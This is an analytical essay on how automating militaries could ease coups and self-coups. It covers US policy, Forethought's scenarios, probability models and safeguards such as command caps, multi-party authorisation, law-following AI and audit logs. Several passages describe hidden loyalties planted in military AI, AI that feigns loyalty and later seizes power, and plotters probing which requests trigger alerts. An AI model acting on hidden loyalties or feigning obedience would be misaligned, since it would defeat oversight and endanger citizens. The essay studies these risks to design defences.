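Most of the US military's AI is decision support, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). These systems greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran, but American drones still need a lot of work from their pilots. Forces in Ukraine and the Middle East use cheap semi-autonomous drones, some of which can follow a target after a person has chosen it. Existing fully autonomous weapons mostly do narrow jobs. Israel's decades-old Harpy, for example, circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into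 it, but it could not hold a parliament building or arrest a president.

The categories are blurry, since a drone may need a pilot on one flight and fly itself on the next if its software allows both. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

American policy leaves room for much more autonomy. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no rule requires a human to be "in the loop", although officials often cite one. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires an extra review before some systems are developed, but Lawfare notes that it doesn't prohibit any type. In 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update to ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command".

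The Pentagon's 2027 budget request also included about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received roughly $226 million, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would build and provide autonomous systems for the whole military (Reuters, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants the command to start working by 1 October 2027 and to bring scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters.

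The new Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't yet put America's drones under one officer's control. Its approved mission is mostly to build and sustain the machines, and each service will have its own component command (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). U.S. Southern Command, a regional headquarters, had already created a separate body with the same name in April (U.S. Southern Command, *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Congress also has some influence, because it would have to authorise the new command and the start-up money depends on a bill that may not pass (Myers, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, 2026). But the memo that Vincent obtained says that if Congress doesn't legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities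 as necessary".

### Forces loyal to one person

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar look further ahead in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. They note that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to help. If AI could do all these jobs, including controlling robots that fully replace soldiers, a leader would no longer have to persuade anyone to cooperate.

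This would happen only if the machines were loyal to the leader, and Forethought gives several reasons why they might be. The head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces, so a demand that machines obey him sounds reasonable. Engineers would struggle to specify what a machine should do when a president and a court disagree about the law. In a war, a government might also deploy the machines before resolving such questions. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, and in some circumstances the robots carry out his illegal orders.

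The American memorandum leaves much the same gap. A machine that follows the chain of command shouldn't obey a rogue colonel, but it would still take orders from the president, who is at the top of that chain. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum does make commanders personally accountable for keeping AI from censoring speech or enabling unauthorised surveillance. That helps as long as their superiors want to enforce it.

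Forethought adds that automating only part of a military could be enough for a coup, because past coups "have succeeded with just a few battalions" when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Small forces have often won coups, but usually because other commanders expected them to win and stood aside. This happens most easily where coups are familiar. Forethought itself says that soldiers in mature democracies stay loyal and expect other soldiers to do the same. A few automated battalions in Berlin would therefore face an army that expected to resist them, and they would have to defeat it or make their orders look lawful. Machines would still have an advantage over human troops, because commanders watching them would see no signs of desertion. The Soviet coup of 1991 collapsed partly because its troops seemed to be deserting.

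The report also describes ways people outside the chain of command could gain control, including hidden loyalties in military AI, hacking, and secretly building up a private force.

### Ten commanders or one operator

Suppose an illegal order needs ten commanders to cooperate, and each has an 80% chance of complying. If they decide independently, all ten comply about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If one operator who is equally likely to comply controls machines that do the work of all ten, the order is carried out 80% of the time.

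That difference could decide whether a leader attempts a coup. In the earlier example, a chief of staff waited until his chance of success was at least 71%. A president with the same payoffs would attempt a self-coup that needed only the operator, but not one that needed all ten commanders. If machines replaced seven of the ten units, he would need the operator and three commanders. His chance of success would then be 41% (0.8⁴), nearly four times his chance with ten commanders but still too low for him to try.

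Real soldiers watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the order looks likely to succeed. Each commander has a 95% chance of complying if it does, and a 45% chance if it looks doubtful. A commander's overall chance of complying is still 80%, but the chance that all ten comply is now 42%. If they copied each other perfectly, that chance would be 80%, and ten commanders would be no more likely to block the order than one operator.

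The result changes if the leader needs only some of the commanders.

| | All ten must comply | Any six are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ten commanders deciding independently | 11% | 97% |
| Ten commanders watching each other | 42% | 78% |
| One operator | 80% | 80% |

If the leader needs any six of the ten commanders, scattered refusals hardly matter, because he can succeed without the other four. Refusals that spread, as they did among French conscripts in Algeria, are a greater threat to him. In this example, then, automation helps him most when he needs particular people and makes little difference when he needs any six of ten who watch each other.

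The bottom row is probably too optimistic, because a leader can choose his operator. If the first one refuses and the leader has time to appoint another who is equally likely to refuse, the chance that one of them obeys rises to 96%. He might also operate the controls himself. Replacing several commanders takes longer, and a delay of a few hours was enough for South Korea's assembly to vote down martial law in 2024.

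### The link between an army and its population

Soldiers' consent also limits what a government can do even when nobody is planning a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states serve their people partly because they need their labour, taxes and military service. A government can't antagonise its security forces too much, or badly harm the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organisations.

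Automation could weaken both connections through lawful purchases, each made to keep up with a rival state. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a *rentier state*, which gets its money from sources such as oil and so has less need to please its taxpayers. They also expect AI surveillance to help governments predict unrest and suppress it early.

The historical evidence only partly supports this argument. Conscription went along with wider voting rights for men, but democracies with conscript armies were no safer from coups. An army's link to the population can also be weak without automation, as it was in Mobutu's Zaire. But rulers who recruit from a small group eventually run out of people. Saddam Hussein had to recruit from outside his home town when he expanded the Republican Guard, and he then trusted it less. With enough machines, a few dozen of a ruler's relatives might be able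 to run a force of that size.

### Machines still depend on people

An army without infantry would still need technicians, suppliers and people to run its communications. In 2011 the US Air Force estimated that keeping one Predator drone in the air around the clock took about 168 people. Anyone who seized power with today's drones would need many such people to keep working.

Technicians are a weaker check on a coup than soldiers, because a coup usually takes hours or days and a drone they serviced last week can still fly today. Their refusal to work would be a bigger problem for a new ruler trying to stay in power. Forethought expects AI to replace strikers eventually, but that would require automating much of the economy as well as the army.

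A supplier could act faster if it controls a connection or software that its equipment needs. Elon Musk, for example, declined to provide Starlink for a Ukrainian attack. Foreign suppliers have slower forms of leverage. Steckler says that mass-producing autonomous drones in the United States would require alternatives to Chinese components, and that these alternatives don't exist yet.

The US government is trying to reduce its suppliers' power. According to Small Wars Journal, the 2026 memorandum requires contracts to bar vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. Nguyen and Horowitz add in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that agencies must end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use. Many people see this as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with the AI company Anthropic.

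There is a good case for these rules, because an army can't rely on weapons that a company might switch off in battle, and a company with that power could use it to help plotters. But in a self-coup, the person staging it would lead the federal government that must approve disabling the machines.

Communications staff could stop remotely operated drones by cutting the link to their pilots. Cutting communications would work less well against autonomous weapons, which armies want partly because they keep working when an enemy jams the radio.

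### Fewer coups by officers, more seizures by leaders

Unlike soldiers, machines don't resent missed promotions or unpaid allowances. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, "if successfully controlled", don't build independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction, which makes them attractive to governments. An army that replaced some of its soldiers with such systems would have fewer people who could join a mutiny like the one in Niger in August 2026.

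Coups by officers outside the political elite would probably decline the most. These coups made up most of the attempts that Albrecht and colleagues studied, and they depend on troops following a captain or colonel against his superiors. In the earlier example, the captain would attempt a coup only if his chance of success was at least 36%. If automation cut his chance from 40% to 20%, he would stay loyal. But a general or president who controlled the machines would still have ambitions, and would have a much better chance of achieving them.

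If a ruler used automated forces to carry out a self-coup, the usual statistics could make this look like progress, because Powell and Thyne don't count self-coups. Such a ruler might also be harder to remove. Portugal's captains could overthrow a dictatorship in 1974 because they had soldiers to lead, but Forethought warns that a ruler with loyal AI systems could stay in power indefinitely.

This assumes that the machines really are under control. Forethought also considers AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, help with a coup and later take power themselves.

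### How advanced the AI would have to be

Forethought says its scenarios need AI far beyond what existed in April 2025. It assumes systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, along with robots that can do a soldier's physical work. It considered this plausible within five or ten years.

AI has improved a lot since then, especially at computer work, but armies have been slower to adopt autonomous machines. Steckler blames entrenched habits, slow bureaucracy and a weakened industrial base. He thinks a total war with a rival like China would reduce most barriers to adoption, but that some technical and industrial problems would still take time to solve, perhaps too long to help in that war. Forethought expects AI researchers to speed up military technology enormously, so today's obstacles could be a poor guide to the 2030s.

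The argument is therefore much stronger as a warning about what full automation would allow than as a forecast of when it will happen. If machines replace soldiers and obey one person, that person clearly needs less consent. The idea has not been tested in a coup, and the report's scenarios are invented. Partial automation could matter sooner in a small state with a weak army. In Niamey in 2026, at most a few hundred Russians helped save a junta from mutineers. A ruler with enough imported drones and a few loyal operators might not need such foreign help.

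### The effect on earlier safeguards

Automation would affect the existing safeguards against coups and self-coups very unevenly.

| Safeguard | Likely effect of automation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers' refusal | Much weaker | Fewer people have to carry out an order |
| Uncommitted units | Weaker | Fewer commanders can change the outcome by choosing a side |
| Crowds | Weaker | Fewer soldiers have to face the people they might shoot |
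| Strikes | Survive for now | A ruler still needs people to run the economy |
| Courts and legislatures | Survive, but with less force behind them | They need someone to carry out their decisions |
| Control of military budgets | Survives | Machines, parts and software cost money |
| Foreign intervention | Survives | Foreign forces can attack machines and cut off supplies |
| Counterbalancing | Stronger for rulers | A small loyal group can run a larger guard |
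| Monitoring of officers | Could become stronger | Machines can record the orders they receive |
| Multi-party authorisation | Could become stronger | Software can block an action until several people approve it |

Crowds could lose influence even if a human still approves every shot, because a distant operator may be less reluctant to fire on civilians. In the earlier example, that reluctance raised a commander's threshold for joining a coup from 0.48 to 0.70. If the operator felt only a fifth of it, the threshold would fall to 0.52.

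Automation could ease the guardianship dilemma for rulers. Saddam Hussein had to choose between an army that fought well and one he could trust. A ruler with machines that follow his orders could have a force that fights well and doesn't threaten him. The people he governs would have less protection from him, because the officers those machines replaced could have refused his orders as well as overthrown him.

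Better records could help civilians supervise the officers who remain. In the example based on Feaver's theory, an officer who gained 10 from evading an order faced an expected punishment of 8. If machine logs raised the chance of catching him from 50% to 90%, the expected punishment would rise to 14.4, so he would comply. The same logs would help a legislature supervise a president only if he couldn't alter them or keep them secret.

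## Safeguards for automated forces

Soldiers' reluctance checks their leaders without anyone having planned it, but an army that replaces soldiers with machines would have to design its checks. Forethought has made the fullest set of proposals. Its 2025 report on AI-enabled coups recommends rules for military AI, and a later post, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, adds several more.

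### Keeping several people in command

Forethought proposes capping the number of autonomous weapons any one person can command. It would keep the normal chain of command and put junior officers in charge of small groups of machines, so that a general could command a large force only through them. Suppose it takes 200 armed drones to hold a capital, and each commander again has an 80% chance of complying. With a cap of 50 drones each, a plotter needs four commanders, and the chance that all four comply is 41%. Lowering the cap to 20 means he needs ten commanders, which reduces his chance to 11%.

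The right cap is hard to set, since a force too small to matter in Washington might be enough to seize power in Niamey. A cap on weapons also misses machines that could be converted into them. Forethought therefore recommends similar limits on general-purpose robots that could quickly become a fighting force, and close oversight of factories that could switch to making weapons.

Another option is multi-party authorisation, which is already used for nuclear weapons. A large group of machines could act together only after several people had approved their orders. Forethought suggests requiring more approvals for bigger changes of objective, and possibly letting a court veto unlawful orders.

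The voting rule affects both how often lawful orders fail and how often unlawful ones get through. In the earlier example, where four officials all had to approve, 19% of lawful orders failed, which no army would accept in a war. Letting any three of five officials approve cuts that failure rate to about 0.1%, but it raises the share of unlawful orders that get through from 24% to 84%, because an order can pass even if two officials refuse. It may be better to require unanimity only for orders that are rarely urgent, such as moving armed machines into the capital. As with countersignatures, the leader must also be unable to replace the approvers.

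*Geofencing* uses software to disable a weapon outside a permitted area. Forethought tentatively suggests that fully autonomous weapons should work only abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems. Human soldiers would deal with any domestic uprising. Geofencing is probably the most useful of the simple limits, because a leader who wanted to use force against his own citizens would still need soldiers to agree.

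However, a country under invasion needs its weapons at home, so somebody must have the power to decide that an invasion has begun. A leader staging a self-coup could abuse that power by claiming that protesters were foreign agents. Armies also routinely jam and fake satellite navigation signals. An enemy could easily disable a weapon that shut down whenever it lost its position, while a weapon that kept going could cross the boundary.

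### Hidden loyalties

All these limits work only if the machines obey the officers in charge of them. A company executive or a foreign spy might have trained them to serve somebody else during a coup. Forethought mainly recommends buying from several independent suppliers, so that no single one could corrupt the whole force. The suppliers would also have to use AI from different developers in their design work, since a shared system could plant the same hidden loyalty in all their products.

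Independent auditors could examine the models, training data and code. Developers could also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model, which would reveal any later tampering. As a last resort, Forethought wants a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI behaving as intended. However, a plotter who controlled the switch could use it to disable loyal forces.

The Pentagon already deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to records described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). But having four suppliers gives no protection against a president whose orders all four systems carry out, and it makes a supplier that objects easier to replace.

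### AI that refuses illegal orders

The most ambitious proposal is to design AI systems that refuse to break the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents (systems that can do an expert's computer work) in sensitive government jobs should be loyal to the people who instruct them, but only within the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders, and would also refuse to use illegal means to carry out a lawful order. They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so serves its user.

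In one of their scenarios, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military hacking agents to kill her opponent. The agents take control of the opponent's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human commandos might refuse such an order on moral grounds or because a later government could prosecute them, but an AI agent has no career to lose and can't go to prison. Lawfare adds that civil servants have legal protection if they refuse to break the law, and says there is no reason to expect AI systems to resist a president by default.

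Suing a government after its AI agents break the law is a weak remedy because governments and their officials have immunity from many lawsuits. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues therefore argue for controls before deployment. The law would give AI agents duties but not necessarily rights, and a government would have to show that an agent reliably followed the law before giving it a sensitive job. They also suggest that Congress could declare official acts by untested agents void, or that government AI agents could run only on chips that reject uncertified agents.

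The agents wouldn't have to obey every law. O'Keefe and colleagues care much more about agents obeying the constitution and laws against murder than laws against jaywalking. They prefer law to ethical principles chosen by a company because elected legislators make laws, anyone can look them up, and courts settle disputes about them.

AI has become much better at legal reasoning. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that one OpenAI model's best grade on law school exams in 2022 was a B, while a later model earned several A+ grades in 2025. Making a model obey the law is harder than making it reason well about the law. Developers can't guarantee that trained behaviour will hold up in unfamiliar situations, and a model with a hidden loyalty might obey the law perfectly until a coup begins.

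### When the law is unclear

An agent facing a disputed law could rely on its own reading, but that reading might be eccentric, and thousands of copies could act on it at once. The agent could instead predict what a court would decide, although many legal limits on the executive never come before a court. When making that prediction, it would also have to ignore improper ways of winning, such as bribing a judge or obtaining a presidential pardon.

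Court rulings can also change, as they did over the National Guard's deployment to Los Angeles. A machine that followed the latest ruling would have taken part for months in a deployment that an appeals court later found probably illegal.

Designers must also decide how sure an agent should be that an order is illegal before refusing it. An agent that refused at a 10% chance of illegality would obstruct ordinary government, while one that waited for 90% might accept almost any order that a government lawyer had confidently defended in a memo. O'Keefe and colleagues would let agents take some legal risk, but they don't say how much.

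An illegal plan can look lawful to a machine that sees only part of it. A plotter might order one system to close a bridge, another to cut the power to a building and a third to fly troops across the city. Forethought warns that some misuse becomes apparent only over many separate sessions. Designers could have machines follow the example of Colonel Kim Moon-sang in Seoul and hold up any armed movement near a parliament until someone explains its purpose, but plotters could still lie.

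A constitutional crisis is harder still, because the branches disagree about who has the authority to decide. An American president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could constitutionally require AI agents to reject such an interpretation. If the agents followed the courts instead, a single district judge might change how all of them behave overnight. The article suggests giving such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

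Forethought worries that automated forces could give judges too much power. If a supreme court claimed the powers of the president and the legislature today, soldiers would probably ignore it. Machines trained to defer completely to the court would obey, so the judges could stage a coup. Forethought considers having machines predict what the judges would say if they were acting in good faith, but admits that this is less well defined than following their actual rulings. It recommends most firmly that the machines be tested before deployment on an enormous range of cases, including absurd ones.

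Some real crises would have been easier for such a machine than others. In South Korea, a law-following drone should have stopped enforcing martial law once the assembly voted to end it. In Chile in 1973, it should have refused to attack the palace, because the Chamber of Deputies' resolution against President Allende gave nobody the power to depose him. It is much less clear whether it should have obeyed all of Allende's orders.

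Law-following AI offers little protection where the law itself is oppressive. An autocrat's machines might enforce his decrees more reliably than his police do. An elected leader with a compliant legislature could also change the law first and then give orders that were legal.

### Whether refusal defeats civilian control

Some critics think a machine that can refuse orders itself threatens civilian control. *Frontier AI, Anthropic, and the Limits of Vendor Power in War*, a commentary by amuse on X, argues that if a model's legal judgment were final, a private algorithm would have a veto over the commander-in-chief, a role the American Constitution does not give AI companies.

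The objection is stronger against machines than against soldiers. A general can replace one stubborn captain, but if every drone runs the same model, one mistake about the law could ground them all during a battle.

Supporters can reply that legislators and judges are civilians too. A machine that refuses to break a statute is enforcing the legislators' decision, as long as it judges only whether an order is legal, not whether it is wise. Soldiers already have a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, and armies still function. Under the same standard, machines would refuse an order to kill a rival candidate but leave most disputed cases to people.

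A machine that refuses an order could also pass it to human officers, who could carry it out themselves and answer for it in court. This would only delay a president with a good legal case, but a president attempting a self-coup would again need soldiers to cooperate. The safeguard works only if the army keeps enough soldiers to carry out such orders. It also does not resolve the complaint about companies unless legislators, rather than developers, decide which laws the machines must follow.

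### Logs and whistleblowers

In a later post, Forethought proposes that the US government keep comprehensive logs of its use of AI and treat them as federal records. Software would flag suspicious activity to an oversight body, such as a special court or a congressional committee. AI companies are poorly placed to do this themselves because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

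Logs would work best against slow preparations, such as repeated tests of whether a drone unit accepts orders from outside its chain of command. They would do much less against a coup completed in one night. A president could also classify the logs or dismiss their auditors, as Trump dismissed inspectors general in 2025.

Whistleblowers can reveal what the records leave out, but a Lawfare article predicts that fewer scandals will come to light as AI replaces the officials who might have reported them. Forethought recommends stronger protection for national security staff, including the freedom to talk to Congress. Its 2025 report also suggests that AI systems should alert independent people if anyone asks for help with a coup. The threat of dismissal wouldn't deter such a system, but it would raise some false alarms, and plotters could test which requests trigger an alert.

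### What binds governments now

Few of the rules in place in late 2026 deal with a seizure of power at home.

| Rule | Whom it restrains | Does it address a domestic seizure of power? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | The US military, until the Pentagon changes it | No, it covers the design, review and use of weapons |
| Reporting rules in US defence acts | The Pentagon | No, but the reports could alert Congress |
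| Anthropic's limits on military use | Customers that accept them | Partly, by barring mass surveillance of citizens |
| Anthropic's constitution for Claude | Its general models, but not its military deployments | Yes |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI's models | Indirectly, by requiring them to obey the law |
| Proposed UN rules on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | No, they concern armed conflict |

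The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for protection against tampering, which would hinder hackers and rogue units. But the officials who review new weapons all answer to the president, and the directive sets no limit on how many weapons one person can command. The White House ordered an update in 2026, and Forethought points out that the Pentagon could rescind the directive at any time.

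Congress could write firmer limits into the annual defence bill, which Forethought considers promising because the bill has to pass every year. Earlier defence acts require the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes its directive on autonomy in weapons and to report on its deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Senate committee's 2027 bill proposes a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, which would reorganise these forces but wouldn't by itself limit their use at home.

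### Anthropic and the Department of War

In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over whether an AI company could set such limits itself. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of citizens. Deseret News (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to end the company's $200 million contract unless it allowed all lawful military uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that both uses were technically legal but still refused. President Trump accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution.

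The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts (Anthropic, 2026). During the summer, a judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work the contract allowed.

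The government says the dispute is about who commands the military. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that authority did not lie "with a technology company", according to heise online's *Anthropic vs. Pentagon*. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

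Anthropic's two restrictions would deny a leader some useful tools for a self-coup, but a supplier's terms are a fragile safeguard. The Pentagon can buy from a competitor, and voters have no say in what a company permits. Tech Policy Press argues that Congress should debate the limits openly instead of leaving a cabinet secretary and a chief executive to negotiate them. That seems right, but those negotiations are one of the few checks until Congress acts.

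Anthropic's published constitution for Claude goes further than the company's contract did. It compares Claude's refusal to help with an illegitimate seizure of power to a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters. But *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that the constitution doesn't govern military deployments, where a refusal would matter most. According to *Law-Following AI*, OpenAI's Model Spec instructs models to comply with applicable laws. It is unclear how reliably either company's models follow these instructions.

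### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) found no binding standards for how countries design, test or deploy military AI, and little progress on a useful definition. One influential proposal would cover only weapons that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations without human help, which excludes most of the weapons armies have or will soon have.

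The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, which currently does not cover riots and similar internal disturbances. An agreement reached under it might therefore not apply to a leader who used drones against protesters or a parliament.

Inspectors would also struggle to check whether a state was complying. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares AI with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, which looked identical from outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable measurement can show how an AI system will behave. A government could show inspectors a drone that refused illegal orders and change its software the next day. A digital fingerprint of the original software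 would reveal the change, but only if inspectors could come back and check.
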